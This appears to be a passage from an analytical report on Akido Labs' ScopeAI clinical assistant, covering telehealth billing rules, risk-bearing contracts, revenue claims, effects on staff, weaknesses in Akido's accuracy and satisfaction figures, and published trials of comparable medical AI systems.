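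This is a small burden for a cardiology clinic with regular patients. It matters more in street medicine, where the fourfold claim is otherwise strongest, because many of the people outreach workers meet have no doctor. A few minutes of video on the worker's tablet would satisfy the rule, but a doctor would have to be free at that moment. In most cases she could not leave the day's new patients until the evening.

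The statute behind these rules, Public.Law's *Welfare and Institutions Code section 14132.725*, requires equal pay only if the care meets the usual medical standard and the requirements of the billing code. A provider could therefore earn as much from a 5-minute review as from a 20-minute appointment, but only if the review counts as the same service. Medi-Cal's managed care plans, the public and private insurers that the state pays to cover Medi-Cal members, must also pay the in-person rate unless they agree on a different rate with the provider. Akido does not appear to have said how it bills for ScopeAI visits, and it may have such agreements.

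Medicare is much stricter. According to *Store-and-Forward*, from the Center for Connected Health Policy (CCHP), a national resource centre on telehealth law, Medicare pays for asynchronous telehealth visits only in federal demonstration projects in Alaska and Hawaii. Elsewhere the practitioner must have a live exchange with the patient, usually by video. Medicare does pay separately for some smaller remote services, such as reviewing a photograph sent by an established patient, but these don't replace an office visit. Cardiologists and lung specialists see many older patients on Medicare, so this rule alone could keep a specialty clinic well below four times its old volume.

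California law restricts private insurers more than the 2025 report might suggest. According to CCHP, they cannot require in-person contact before paying for covered care that a provider has appropriately delivered by telehealth, and the legal definition of telehealth includes asynchronous care. But this rule does not stop an insurer from requiring a phone call, and the insurer can also argue that a particular visit was not appropriate for telehealth.

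California's rules don't apply in Akido's other states. CCHP notes that many states define telehealth as care delivered in real time, which excludes asynchronous review, while others allow it with limits. New York's and Rhode Island's Medicaid programmes set their own terms, and Akido does not appear to have explained how it would be paid for an unattended review in either state.

### How does a risk-bearing contract change the incentive?

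When an insurer pays for each visit, a clinic earns more by fitting in more visits. A risk-bearing contract pays the provider a set sum for each patient, so the provider keeps what it saves and bears the loss if care costs more than expected. Billing rules matter less under such a contract, because payment doesn't depend on whether a particular review counts as a visit. Akido seems to be moving toward these contracts. Akido Labs wrote in January 2026 that it was growing its "risk-bearing care models", but it didn't name the insurers or give the terms.

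Under a hypothetical contract, a provider receives $6,000 a year for each of 1,000 patients, or $6 million in all. It spends $600,000 on clinic visits, $3 million on hospital care and $2.2 million on everything else, which leaves $200,000. If ScopeAI cuts the cost of clinic visits by 40%, the provider saves $240,000 and more than doubles its margin. If ScopeAI also cuts hospital costs by 10%, the provider saves another $300,000. The smaller percentage cut saves more because the provider spends five times as much on hospital care as on clinic visits.

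This is why a fall in emergency visits would be so valuable to Akido. Pennic reports that visits fell by 55% in the company's Los Angeles street medicine programme. If that figure is accurate and Akido's contracts cover hospital care, Akido would keep much of the saving. Some risk-bearing contracts cover only doctors' services, however, and under those the insurer keeps any savings on hospital care.

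The same contract also partly penalises careless medicine. In the example, if hurried reviews missed enough illness to raise hospital costs by 10%, the provider would lose more than it had saved on visits. This gives Akido a better reason to keep patients well than a fee for each visit would. But the penalty only works for mistakes that become expensive while the patient is still covered by the contract. Unlike a missed heart attack, which costs money immediately, a missed cancer may not cost anything for three years, by which time the patient may have another insurer. A provider paid a set sum also saves money whenever it skips a test or referral, whether or not the patient needed it.

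Such contracts often pay more for patients with more recorded illnesses, because those patients cost more to treat. A 45-minute interview could turn up conditions that a rushed doctor would have missed, which would help patients and raise the payment. It could also add doubtful diagnoses to the record. There is no public evidence that Akido is recording doubtful diagnoses, but an insurer would be wise to track how the number of diagnoses per patient changes after a clinic adopts ScopeAI.

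### What does the revenue growth show?

Akido Labs reported "300% growth into the mid-nine figures" in January 2026, without saying what had grown. In July, Fierce Healthcare reported that revenue had grown 300% between 2024 and 2025. Taken literally, that means revenue quadrupled, and "mid-nine figures" suggests it rose from about $125 million to around $500 million a year. Akido is a private company and does not appear to have published accounts or said whether it makes a profit.

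The network had about 500,000 patients both after the Rhode Island deal and in January 2026, so revenue per patient would have risen from roughly $250 to $1,000 a year. ScopeAI visits are unlikely to explain this increase, because at $100 a visit, an extra $375 million would take 3.75 million more visits, or more than seven for every patient in the network.

A move to risk-bearing contracts would explain the jump in revenue much better. When a provider takes responsibility for all of a patient's care, it may count the whole payment as revenue, including the part it passes on to hospitals. Revenue can then multiply without any more visits or much more profit. This is an inference, but it fits the size of the jump and Akido's emphasis on risk. If it is right, the growth is evidence that insurers are willing to trust Akido with large budgets, but weak evidence of how well ScopeAI works.

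Oak HC/FT's claim that Akido's patient base was growing by 100% a year has a similar weakness, since the Rhode Island deal alone had nearly doubled the number of patients.

### What is Akido doing in Rhode Island and New York?

Akido's majority on the board of the Rhode Island venture gives it control of a business with long experience of the "value-based" contracts it wants, which reward results and lower costs instead of the number of visits. The Rhode Island Primary Care Physicians Corporation had used this kind of payment for more than 20 years when the deal was announced. In 2014 it joined with two hospital systems to form Integra, an accountable care organisation, which is a group of providers jointly responsible for the cost and quality of its patients' care. Before the deal, the corporation's practices also shared nurses, pharmacists and mental health services to help keep patients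 out of hospital.

This makes Rhode Island attractive to Akido even if doctors there never adopt the assistant-led visit. A family doctor who gets a better history from ScopeAI might order the right test sooner, and both she and Akido could gain from the saving. But Akido does not appear to have published how many Rhode Island practices use ScopeAI, or any results from them.

The New York operation is smaller and quite different. In a job advertisement, Akido Labs describes launching the Worker Healthy Living Program with the Workers Benefit Fund and the Independent Drivers Guild, which represents ride-share drivers. TrendWatching's *AI-powered mobile clinics take to the streets*, drawing on a Wall Street Journal report, describes a plan to post employees with ScopeAI at convenient places around the city. Drivers lose income when they stop for an appointment, so a short visit near where they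 already wait makes sense.

The sign-up form describes a more modest service. The Independent Drivers Guild's *Worker Healthy Living Program* lists in-person visits only in Brooklyn and Queens, and video visits for drivers in New York, New Jersey, Connecticut and Pennsylvania. Another version of the Guild's form offers free appointments with a physician, a dietitian and a health coach for problems such as diabetes, high blood pressure and poor sleep. That version describes the programme as "AI-enabled" but doesn't mention an assistant-led interview. A driver who talks to a doctor by video is getting ordinary telehealth, perhaps with ScopeAI processing the conversation.

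It isn't clear who pays Akido for this. Drivers must belong to a scheme called Drivers Benefits. QNS (2024), a local news site in Queens, reported that a 2.75% surcharge on passengers' fares funds the scheme's benefits. The surcharge may also pay for Akido's services, but Akido and its partners do not appear to have confirmed this or said how many drivers have enrolled.

### What happens to the jobs?

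Medical assistants would gain the most responsibility. They measure blood pressure and take patients to a room in an ordinary clinic, but in a ScopeAI visit they conduct the whole interview, usually with nobody else there to catch a misheard answer. Akido calls them "trained", but it does not appear to have published how long the training lasts or whether the new duties bring higher pay.

There is a good case for paying the assistants more. In the earlier example, nine assistants conduct 80 interviews a day. Raising each assistant's pay by $10,000 a year would add about $5 to the cost of a visit, which would still be far cheaper than an ordinary visit. A clinic that pays badly will also keep losing people who have learned to do the job well. But the software puts downward pressure on pay, because if anyone can read the questions from a screen, an employer can hire less experienced people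 and replace them more easily.

The model could also create work for people who would never have had a clinical job. In January 2026 the Future Communities Institute (2026) announced the Bay Area street programme as a way for community health workers to provide more services to more patients. Siegler says some of Akido's outreach workers have "lived experience", which often means they have been homeless. They may be better than a doctor at persuading a frightened person to talk.

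For doctors, the outcome depends on how Akido uses the time it saves. Samant has promised them more time for work that only a human doctor can do, but a doctor who reviews 80 notes in 400 minutes has no time left for anything else. At 50 patients a day, with 5-minute reviews, she could spend half the day on 40 notes and the other half with the 10 patients who need her. Many doctors might prefer that to their present job, but it would still be more tiring than it sounds, because the assistants would handle all the sore throats and routine check-ups that now give doctors some rest.

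Medicine@Brown, a magazine from Brown University's medical school, describes the common fear that employers will justify the cost of AI by asking doctors to see more patients. Akido says it aims to have each doctor see more patients. Whether doctors lose jobs as a result depends on demand. A clinic with a four-month waiting list can treat more people with the same doctors, but one with empty appointments would need fewer doctors. The risk of job losses is greatest in specialties where the AAMC foresees a surplus of doctors.

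So far there are more predictions than measurements. Pifer Parduhn (2026) reported in *AI is coming for primary care*, from a health technology conference in November, that experts expect AI to let primary care doctors manage more patients, or to replace those doctors. Akido could supply better evidence than most, since its systems should record when a doctor opens a note and when she signs it. It does not appear to have published those times or shown that its doctors finish work earlier.

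## What do Akido's own figures show?

Before Akido introduces ScopeAI in a new medical specialty, it tests the software on historical patient records. MIT Technology Review reported in September 2025 that ScopeAI must include the correct diagnosis in its first three suggestions in at least 92% of cases. Akido does not appear to have published ScopeAI's score in any specialty or the number of cases tested. The threshold is still sensible because it gives Akido a reason to hold back software that isn't ready.

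High top-three accuracy is much easier to achieve than high top-one accuracy, the share of cases in which the first suggestion is right. Suppose that 30% of the patients at a heart clinic have high blood pressure, 20% have narrowed arteries and 15% have an irregular heartbeat. A program that listed those three diagnoses in that order for everyone, without reading any records, would have a top-three accuracy of 65% but a top-one accuracy of only 30%. A list of three makes sense as a prompt for a doctor, who can pick the right one. But ScopeAI also drafts a treatment plan, probably based mainly on its first suggestion. If so, top-one accuracy is the better guide to the plan's quality.

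The test also needs an answer key, and the obvious one is the diagnosis a doctor recorded. Doctors make mistakes, and often enter a provisional diagnosis or one that fits a billing code. ScopeAI would gain a point for repeating a doctor's mistake and could lose one for correcting it. If 90% of the recorded diagnoses were right, a score of 92% could mean a real accuracy anywhere from 82% (the software repeats every mistake) to 100% (its lists always include the true illness, even when the record is wrong). So the test may understate ScopeAI's accuracy. Kaul and Khurshid (2026) argue in *Position: Medical AI Neglects Real Treatment Outcomes* that treating human opinion as the truth makes it hard to recognise an AI that outperforms the experts.

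The bigger problem is that a finished record already contains much of what a good interview would have to find. A doctor who suspects heart failure asks whether the patient gets breathless lying flat, and writes down the answer. Software that reads the record gets that answer without having to generate the question. The record may also contain blood results, physical exam findings, or a prescription that reveals the diagnosis, such as one for insulin. Akido may remove such clues before testing, but there is no public account of how it prepares the records.

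The effect on accuracy in the clinic could be large. Suppose ScopeAI lists the right diagnosis in 92% of cases when it has all the important facts, but in only 40% when one is missing. If its interviews missed an important fact in 10% of cases, its overall accuracy would fall to about 87%. If they did so in 25% of cases, it would fall to 79%.

### Eighty misses in a thousand

At a score of exactly 92%, the software misses 80 of every 1,000 test cases, and the severity of those misses matters more than their number. A missed blood clot in the lung can kill, but mistaking one viral cough for another makes little difference because the treatment is much the same. If 50 of the 1,000 patients had a dangerous illness, software that never listed any of those illnesses could still score 95% and pass.

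Researchers can measure how severe an AI system's errors are. In July 2026, researchers at Stanford, Harvard and the ARISE network released NOHARM, a benchmark (a standard test for comparing AI systems) (Fortune, 2026). They ran 1,100 real cases through several AI models and collected about 13,000 annotations from doctors to score the answers for harm to patients. Akido could sort ScopeAI's misses in a similar way, and a count of the dangerous ones would be more useful than the 92% figure.

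After a tool from Doximity ranked first on NOHARM, Daniel Nadler, who runs its competitor OpenEvidence, objected that a rigorous study would not let an AI with a perfect memory ask for a retest. Retesting is also relevant to Akido's threshold, because repeated attempts raise the chance of passing even without memory. Software with a true accuracy of 90% has about a 20% chance of reaching 92% on a sample of 200 cases, but almost a 70% chance of doing so at least once in five attempts on fresh samples. Outsiders don't know whether a version of ScopeAI that fails can be retested, or on which cases.

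These figures don't show that ScopeAI is worse than a doctor, because some doctors would miss more than 80 diagnoses in 1,000, even with three guesses at each. Akido could compare the two by giving a group of its own physicians the same records with the diagnoses removed.

### What is TAMSS?

Pennic reported in July 2026 that Akido had evaluated ScopeAI against 203,000 real encounters, presumably mostly visits, using a benchmark called the Total Addressable Medical Situation Space (TAMSS). She said the purpose was "to ensure model accuracy" in complex chronic illness and when patients describe their problems in their own way. A test can only measure accuracy, however, and she gave no score. Healthcare Innovation and MedTech Spectrum did not mention the benchmark in their reports on the announcement. As of early December 2026, no paper, method or result seems to be public.

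If the 203,000 cases are independent, the random error in a score of 92% would be only about a tenth of a percentage point, and an illness that affects one patient in 1,000 would turn up about 200 times. But a large sample doesn't correct a fault that affects every case, such as a clue left in the records. Doctors are also unlikely to have marked so many answers. NOHARM collected about 12 annotations per case, and at that rate TAMSS would have needed 2.4 million. More probably, a computer compared ScopeAI's suggestions with the recorded diagnoses, or another AI model did the marking.

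The type of encounter also matters. If these were old notes by doctors, TAMSS has the same weakness as the 92% test. If they were transcripts of ScopeAI visits, the software had already chosen the questions, and no one can ask the patient new ones. Neither kind of test could show whether a better question would have changed the diagnosis.

For TAMSS to count as evidence, Akido would have to publish roughly the following.

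| Detail | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Number of patients, clinics and dates behind the 203,000 encounters | Ten visits by one patient are not ten independent tests |
| Ages, languages and illnesses of the patients | A good average can hide poor results in one group |
| Overlap with the training data | The software may have learned the answers |
| What ScopeAI received: a recording, a transcript or a finished note | This determines whether the test covers interviewing at all |
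| Who or what marked the answers, and against which diagnosis | The marking may repeat doctors' errors |
| Scores for each specialty, with dangerous misses counted separately | A specialty with easy cases can raise the total |
| Version tested, number of attempts and treatment of failed runs | Each of these can change the score |
| Scores of doctors on the same cases | 92% might be better or worse than ordinary care |

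Other test developers publish many of these details, though not always all. *Doctorina MedBench* (2026), a test built from consultations that doctors invented, counts unique cases instead of transcripts and links variants so that no case counts twice. But its developers did not keep the version number or the date on which they froze the archived test set. They also treated incomplete runs as missing, not wrong, which can inflate the score of a system that tends to leave hard cases unfinished.

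The mix of patients in a benchmark needs particular attention. *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2026) classified 18,707 health questions from six public benchmarks. Only 5.5% were about managing chronic disease, which is the main reason for 39% of visits to doctors' offices in the United States, and only 4.6% mentioned a patient over 65. The researchers say only that these benchmarks provide no evidence on whether AI does worse on the missing cases. They studied questions from consumers, whereas TAMSS apparently draws on real clinics and may well have a better mix. Akido could show whether it does by publishing a table of the patient mix.

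Jocelyn Dee, the Akido street medicine physician quoted by MedTech Spectrum, said that ScopeAI "performs the same way every single time". TAMSS could also check this claim, but Akido would need to run each case several times and report how often the list of diagnoses changed, because language models often give different answers to the same input.

Akido has good reason to keep patients' records private, but it could still publish the rest. *ClinEdge* (2026), a test of AI on difficult real cases, made public its scoring rules, pass mark, protocol, overall results and four of its 32 cases. Its creators kept the other 28 private but invited AI developers to contact them about testing their models on those cases. Results from large datasets can be published too. The American Medical Association's *Intuitive AI portal "drives" patients where they need to go* describes a published study of 3 million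 encounters with KPIN, a tool that analyses patients' symptoms and recommends a suitable kind of appointment.

### Five times more time with whom?

Akido Labs reported in May 2025 that its AI-based visits had delivered "5x more face-to-face time with patients", but it did not give a baseline or the number of visits. In the visits it described, a medical assistant meets the patient, so the extra time may not have been with a doctor.

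Akido's figures almost rule out a doctor spending the whole visit with each patient. If a ScopeAI visit lasts 45 minutes, as Web Summit reported, the baseline visit would last nine minutes. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day for nine minutes each spends three hours face to face. Seeing four times as many patients for 45 minutes each would take her 60 hours a day.

Nine minutes is also short for a whole appointment. It might cover only the time in an ordinary visit when the doctor is looking at the patient rather than a screen. That would be a reasonable baseline, but Akido would then have to exclude the time its assistants spend reading questions from a screen.

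A patient may therefore get more attention overall but less from a doctor. If the doctor comes in for three minutes at the end of a 45-minute visit, face-to-face time has risen fivefold while time with a doctor has fallen by two thirds. The patient could still be better off, because an assistant with 45 minutes can let someone finish a story that a hurried doctor would have cut short. The fivefold figure doesn't show whether the longer conversation leads to better diagnoses.

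### A satisfaction score of 96

The same announcement gave a Net Promoter Score of 96. This score is based on a single survey question, in which people rate from 0 to 10 how likely they are to recommend a service. Those who answer 9 or 10 are promoters, and those who answer 0 to 6 are detractors. Answers of 7 or 8 count only towards the total number of respondents.

Net Promoter Score = percentage of promoters − percentage of detractors

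The score can range from −100 to 100. A score of 96 means that between 96% and 98% of respondents answered 9 or 10. HIT Consultant, a health technology news site, calls any score above 50 excellent and reports a score of 65 among McLeod Health patients whose doctors used AI to write their notes.

Akido has not said how many patients responded to the survey or what the response rate was. If only a fifth replied, and the others would have given the service a score of 50, the overall score would be 59. According to Web Summit, the first AI-run visit was in 2024, in cardiology, so the survey covers at most about the first 16 months of AI-run visits and probably only a few specialties. It doesn't cover the clinics that began using ScopeAI after July 2026.

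Some of the enthusiasm may have little to do with AI. A patient who expected to wait months for a specialist and gets an appointment the next day may be delighted before the interview starts. Quick access is a benefit, but a survey would need separate questions about access and the visit itself.

Satisfaction also doesn't measure whether the diagnosis was right. The man with a tight chest in the earlier example would probably have gone home happy if the doctor had signed the first plan unchanged, because someone had listened to him for 45 minutes and he had a prescription. He could not have known that he had a heart murmur. Patients can judge well whether staff listened, explained things and treated them with respect, but they seldom know when a list of possible diagnoses is missing one.

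### Why a good test score may not help patients

A correct diagnosis helps only if it leads to a treatment that works and that the patient can use. The scabies patient with nowhere to shower, for example, could not use the standard wash. Kaul and Khurshid compare today's medical AI with the clinical trials of the 1990s, which often measured surrogate endpoints, such as the level of a substance in the blood, instead of deaths or other results that mattered to patients. Top-three accuracy is also a surrogate. It is worth measuring because a doctor can hardly treat an illness that nobody has considered, but it doesn't measure what happens after the diagnosis.

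AI systems can also reach correct answers by bad methods. *CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 AI systems on 750 cases drawn from real hospital records. The systems had to establish, for example, whether staff had followed a protocol. The best system got 76.1% right. Scores fell by 4.8 to 14.8 percentage points, and the ranking changed, when correct answers that relied on prohibited shortcuts no longer counted. ScopeAI interviews patients rather than auditing records, so these figures don't apply to it, but it might have the same problem. Software that recognises diabetes from an insulin prescription will do well on old records but may struggle with a patient who has never seen a doctor.

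All 16 systems were also more likely to commit to an answer when they should have deferred than to defer when the answer was clear. A top-three test could encourage the same error if a list of three diagnoses can earn a point but "not enough information" can't, even when another test is needed.

Testing the models one at a time would not be enough either. Chatrath and colleagues cite a finding by Bedi and colleagues that improving individual parts of a medical system with several AI agents did not reliably make the whole system more accurate. ScopeAI also combines several models. In a clinic, an assistant and a doctor work with the software, but a test on historical records covers only the software.

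### The missing comparison

Akido has been using ScopeAI with patients since 2024, but MIT Technology Review reported in September 2025 that the company had not run a study comparing ScopeAI visits with ordinary ones. No such study seems to have become public since. Microsoft has been more cautious with its own diagnostic system. Yildirim (2026) reports in *Microsoft Says Its New AI Is More Than Twice as Good* that the journal Science published the system's results on difficult cases in October 2026, but that the company's AI chief said any real-world use would still require clinical testing.

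An inexpensive first step would be a silent trial, in which the software runs during ordinary visits but nobody sees its suggestions. Lecture slides from Dalhousie University's *What the Paper Doesn't Tell You* call such trials underrated and cite a 2026 review that found 75 of them published between 2015 and 2025. Akido could let ScopeAI listen to visits that doctors lead, then check its suggestions six months later against what turned out to be wrong with the patients. ScopeAI would not have the advantage of a finished record, but the trial would not test its questions, because the doctor would be asking the questions.

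Only a randomised trial would test the whole visit. Consenting patients with a new complaint would have an equal chance of getting an assistant-led ScopeAI visit or an ordinary visit with a doctor. Both groups should wait equally long for their appointments, so that the benefit of being seen sooner isn't mistaken for a difference in the quality of the visit. A third group could see a doctor who uses ScopeAI, since many of the 100 clinics may get that version.

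The main outcome should be serious diagnostic error within six months, meaning a dangerous illness that the visit missed or a harmful treatment for an illness the patient didn't have. Doctors who don't know which kind of visit a patient had would judge this from later records, including those from outside Akido's network, because patients whose clinic has let them down often go elsewhere. The trial should also count each group's deaths, hospital admissions and emergency visits. It should count tests too, since software could avoid misses by sending everyone for a scan. Both groups could answer the same satisfaction survey.

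If ScopeAI lets clinics treat more people, Akido would only have to show that ScopeAI visits are not worse than ordinary visits by more than a small margin. A trial designed to show this is called a non-inferiority trial. If a share *p* of ordinary visits leads to a serious error, and *d* is the largest acceptable increase in that share, each group needs about 21 × *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *d*² patients. A trial of this size has a 90% chance of success if the two kinds of visit are equally safe, and a 2.5% chance if ScopeAI visits are worse by the full margin. The error rates below are illustrations.

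| Serious errors in ordinary visits | Largest acceptable increase | Patients in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2 percentage points | 2,500 |
| 5% | 1 percentage point | 10,000 |
| 1% | 0.5 percentage points | 8,300 |
| 1% | 0.25 percentage points | 33,000 |

A trial of two groups of 10,000 patients would be a reasonable target, with perhaps 4,000 more to allow for people who drop out or can't be traced. Spread across 100 clinics, that is only 240 patients per clinic.

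Akido could object that ScopeAI would have changed by the time the results came in. To allow for this, the trial could let the company update the software as usual and record the version used for each patient. The result would then apply to the way Akido runs its clinics, including its updates, which is what patients and insurers need to know about.

Akido could also use the expansion as an experiment by randomizing the order in which the remaining clinics get ScopeAI. Researchers could then compare clinics that have it with those still waiting. This would require more patients than randomizing individuals, because people at the same clinic tend to be similar, but it would hardly disrupt the company's plans. Akido set up its AI Clinical Advisory Council to provide external oversight, and the council could ask for a random order before the last clinics get ScopeAI.

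## What have trials of similar systems found?

No trial of ScopeAI seems to be public, but researchers have tested most parts of Akido's model separately, using other software. They have had AI interview real patients and propose treatment. In Kenya, they followed more than 9,000 patients to see whether AI advice to clinicians led to better health. Nobody seems to have tested the most unusual part of Akido's visits, an interview in which an assistant reads out the software's questions.

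### Can software interview real patients?

The trial most relevant to ScopeAI's interview tested AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), a Google research system that questions patients by text chat and then suggests diagnoses. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested it at a large primary care practice in Boston between April and November 2025. One hundred adults chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment. AMIE ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for the first half of the study, then switched to the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash because of delays. The doctor who saw each patient received the transcript, a summary and AMIE's list of possible diagnoses. Ninety-eight patients kept their appointments, and eight weeks later three doctors read their records to establish what had been wrong with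 them.

AMIE's first three suggestions included the right diagnosis, or something very close to it, for 75% of patients. Its first suggestion was right for 56%. Because the trial had only 98 patients, AMIE's true top-three accuracy could be anywhere from about 66% to 83%. Akido's threshold for top-three accuracy is 92%, but Akido tests ScopeAI on finished records, while AMIE had to take the history itself, without the patient's medical record or a physical exam. The gap suggests how far a score might fall when software has to gather the facts, as ScopeAI does in the clinic. It doesn't show that ScopeAI is better, because the two systems dealt with different patients.

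Even 75% may be too high. No test confirmed the diagnosis for 52 of the patients, so AMIE's list was compared with the judgement of a doctor who may have read it. If the list influenced the doctor, the comparison was not fully independent. AMIE did score somewhat higher for these patients, though their complaints may have been easier to diagnose.

AMIE also grew about equally confident during a chat, whether its final list of diagnoses was right or wrong. If ScopeAI behaves the same way, its confidence is a poor guide to when to stop asking questions or which patients to pass to the doctor.

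A doctor watched every chat live and could stop it if the patient seemed at risk of harm, but this was never necessary. The doctors made remarks to patients three times, once to rule out an emergency, once to explain when to seek emergency care and once to correct a date AMIE had got wrong. This is encouraging, but no stops in 100 chats is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. At 3%, a doctor handling 80 ScopeAI patients a day would have two or three whose chats needed stopping. No doctor watches Akido's assistant-led visits, so the medical assistant would have to notice the danger.

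The patients were also easier to interview than many of Akido's. They all had a single complaint, spoke English as their main language, already belonged to the practice and owned a computer. The researchers excluded emergencies, known pregnancies and mental health complaints. People over 60 made over half of the practice's urgent care visits in that period, but the participants tended to be younger. Supervisors noticed that older patients often needed more time, because they typed slowly or took many medicines. Akido's assistants solve the typing problem, but long lists of medicines would still take extra time.

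Two more patients had to leave the study mid-chat because they wanted to discuss something other than the complaint they had booked for. One case involved pregnancy and the other mental health. Akido could have the same trouble identifying less complex patients from their stated reason for booking.

Schaekermann (2026) announced the AMIE study's publication in The Lancet in October 2026, in *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*. The study had no comparison group, and Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam (2026) acknowledge in *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study* that it therefore can't show how much AMIE improves on the clinic's usual routine.

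ScopeAI listens to speech, and spoken consultations may be harder for AI than typed ones. *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026) reports a study of 120 telehealth consultations that tested an "AI co-clinician" able to see and hear the patient. Doctors matched or beat it on every measure. They scored 84% for their lists of diagnoses, against 73% for the AI, and 90% for their treatment plans, against 82%. Each of the four groups had only 30 consultations, so the size of these gaps is uncertain. The AI fell furthest behind in empathy, in checking what patients understood, and in asking thoroughly about past illnesses and other symptoms. A good medical assistant could make up for the first two, but the third depends on which questions the software supplies, and an assistant with limited clinical training can't be expected to notice when important questions are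 missing.

The design of the software around a model also matters. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (October 2026) covers 5,960 American adults who used Google's health app. The researchers compared a chatbot with minimal instructions to two versions of a tool that takes people through set steps before a doctor's appointment. Clinicians rated conversations with the structured tool as more comprehensive and about equally safe, and its users more often felt prepared. This supports Akido's decision to build a dedicated system instead of giving its staff a general chatbot. But the researchers surveyed users right after the chat, too early to show whether the appointments went better.

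### Are the software's plans as good as a doctor's?

AMIE produced better treatment plans than doctors when the patients were actors. *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (Palepu, Liévin and colleagues, March 2025) first described this experiment, and Nature published it in June 2026 as *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* (Liévin, Palepu and colleagues). Actors played 100 fictional patients over three visits each, all by text chat. The actors did each case twice, once with AMIE and once with one of 21 primary care doctors, without knowing which was which.

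This version of AMIE used the older Gemini 1.5 Flash, which Google had trained further on medical conversations. One part talked to the patient, while another searched a collection of 627 guideline documents, drafted four plans and merged them into one. After the first visit, specialists judged the overall plan appropriate in 95% of cases for AMIE and 72% for the doctors. After the third, the figures were 98% and 81%. AMIE's treatment instructions were also more precise, for example naming a drug and its dose instead of just recommending an antibiotic.

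However, the test suited AMIE. The researchers wrote the cases to reflect British clinical guidelines, and several of the ratings rewarded plans that followed guidelines. The doctors could consult the same documents but could not read hundreds of pages during a chat. The actors playing patients also had scripts, so they were less likely than real patients to forget a medicine or change their story.

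AMIE no longer had the advantage with the real patients in Boston. Doctors who didn't know who had written each plan found no significant difference in how appropriate or safe the plans were, but they rated the human doctors' plans as more practical and better value for money. The software and the task had also changed between the two studies, so the use of real patients may not fully explain the different results. Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam expected the gap because the doctors could examine the patient, read the medical record and draw on their experience of the clinic. A doctor who reviews a ScopeAI note remotely can read the record but can't examine the patient. Kaul and Khurshid suggest that AI plans may also fall short because doctors learn during their training what happens to the patients they treat, while general medical language models learn mainly from publications, guidelines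 and exam questions.

*Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations* (Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues, 2025) studied K Health's software in routine use at Cedars-Sinai's virtual urgent care service in Los Angeles. The software interviews patients before they see a doctor by video, and suggests treatment as well as diagnoses. It combined older machine-learning methods with fixed rules and was not a language model. Across 461 visits from June and July 2024, experienced doctors rated the software's recommendations as optimal in 77% of visits and the treating doctors' decisions as optimal in 67%. They rated 2.8% of the software's recommendations and 4.6% of the doctors' decisions as potentially harmful, a difference that could be due to chance.

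There are several reasons to discount this result. The raters knew which recommendations came from the software. K Health funded the study, and its employees helped rate the cases. The study covered only five groups of symptoms, such as coughs and urinary complaints, for which the software had already proved accurate. The treating doctors had to scroll down to find the recommendations, and it is unclear how often they looked at them, so the comparison doesn't show how well a doctor does with the software's help.

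K Health's software withheld its recommendations in 133 of 639 visits with complete records, or about one in five, because it couldn't determine whether the patient might need an emergency department. The researchers left these visits out of the comparison. If ScopeAI sent a similar share of patients to the doctor for a full visit, the doctor could handle only about 2.5 times as many patients as before, by the earlier calculation.

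The doctors did better than the software in 11% of visits and worse in 21%. Zeltzer and colleagues found that the software was better at spotting warning signs and following guidelines, but the doctors adapted better when new information came up during the conversation. A doctor who reviews a ScopeAI note afterwards has no such conversation, so she would lose the chance to hear something the interview had missed.

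### Did patients get better?

Only the Kenyan research tracked how patients fared. Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, staffed mainly by clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a supervised year of practice. Its software, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the electronic record while the officer fills it in. A green signal means no concern, yellow offers optional advice, and red requires the officer to read a warning before continuing. At Penda a trained clinician conducts the interview and the AI checks the clinician's work, which reverses the roles in Akido's visits.

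Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied 39,849 visits at 15 clinics after Penda gave the tool to about half of its clinicians. Independent doctors who reviewed the records found 32% fewer errors in history-taking among clinicians with the tool, 16% fewer in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment. At that rate, giving clinicians the tool would prevent one diagnostic error for every 18 visits. Some of the improvement may have been only in the notes, because the reviewers judged care from the records and the tool prompts clinicians to fill gaps in them. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, but the difference was not statistically significant. Employees of Penda and OpenAI wrote most of the study.

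Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) then ran a randomised trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult. They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025 and telephoned them 3 and 14 days after the visit. The main outcome was treatment failure, which included returning with the same symptoms, needing emergency care, or being harmed by a missed diagnosis or a wrong prescription.

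Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. These raw percentages can mislead because the researchers randomised officers, not patients, so the two groups came from different mixes of clinics. One clinic contributed 329 patients to the AI group and 24 to the other. After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with AI, but the uncertainty range was from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial does not establish whether the AI helped.

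In a sample of 2,000 visits from the same trial, officers with AI were more likely to record an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan. Several things could explain why this didn't clearly improve patients' health. Most of the patients were young, and many had infections, which often clear up whatever the clinician does. Officers also fully followed the AI's advice in only 195 of 1,000 red alerts that experts reviewed. The experts considered 42 of those alerts at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate, so ignoring the advice was sometimes right. Finally, the trial was designed to detect a halving of treatment failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

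This is a reason not to treat ScopeAI's notes as evidence of better health, but it doesn't predict how Akido's patients would fare. Only 1.5% of the Kenyan patients were over 55. In a cardiology clinic, a missed diagnosis can do much more damage, and much of it would appear after the first 14 days. A tool that catches or causes a few more of those errors might therefore have a larger effect on health, for better or worse, than it had at Penda.

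Patients in the Penda trial were equally satisfied whether or not their officer had the AI. They did not know whether their officer had it, and the typical visit lasted 11 minutes in both groups. This fits the suspicion that ScopeAI's high satisfaction score is due more to long visits and quick appointments than to the software's medical advice.

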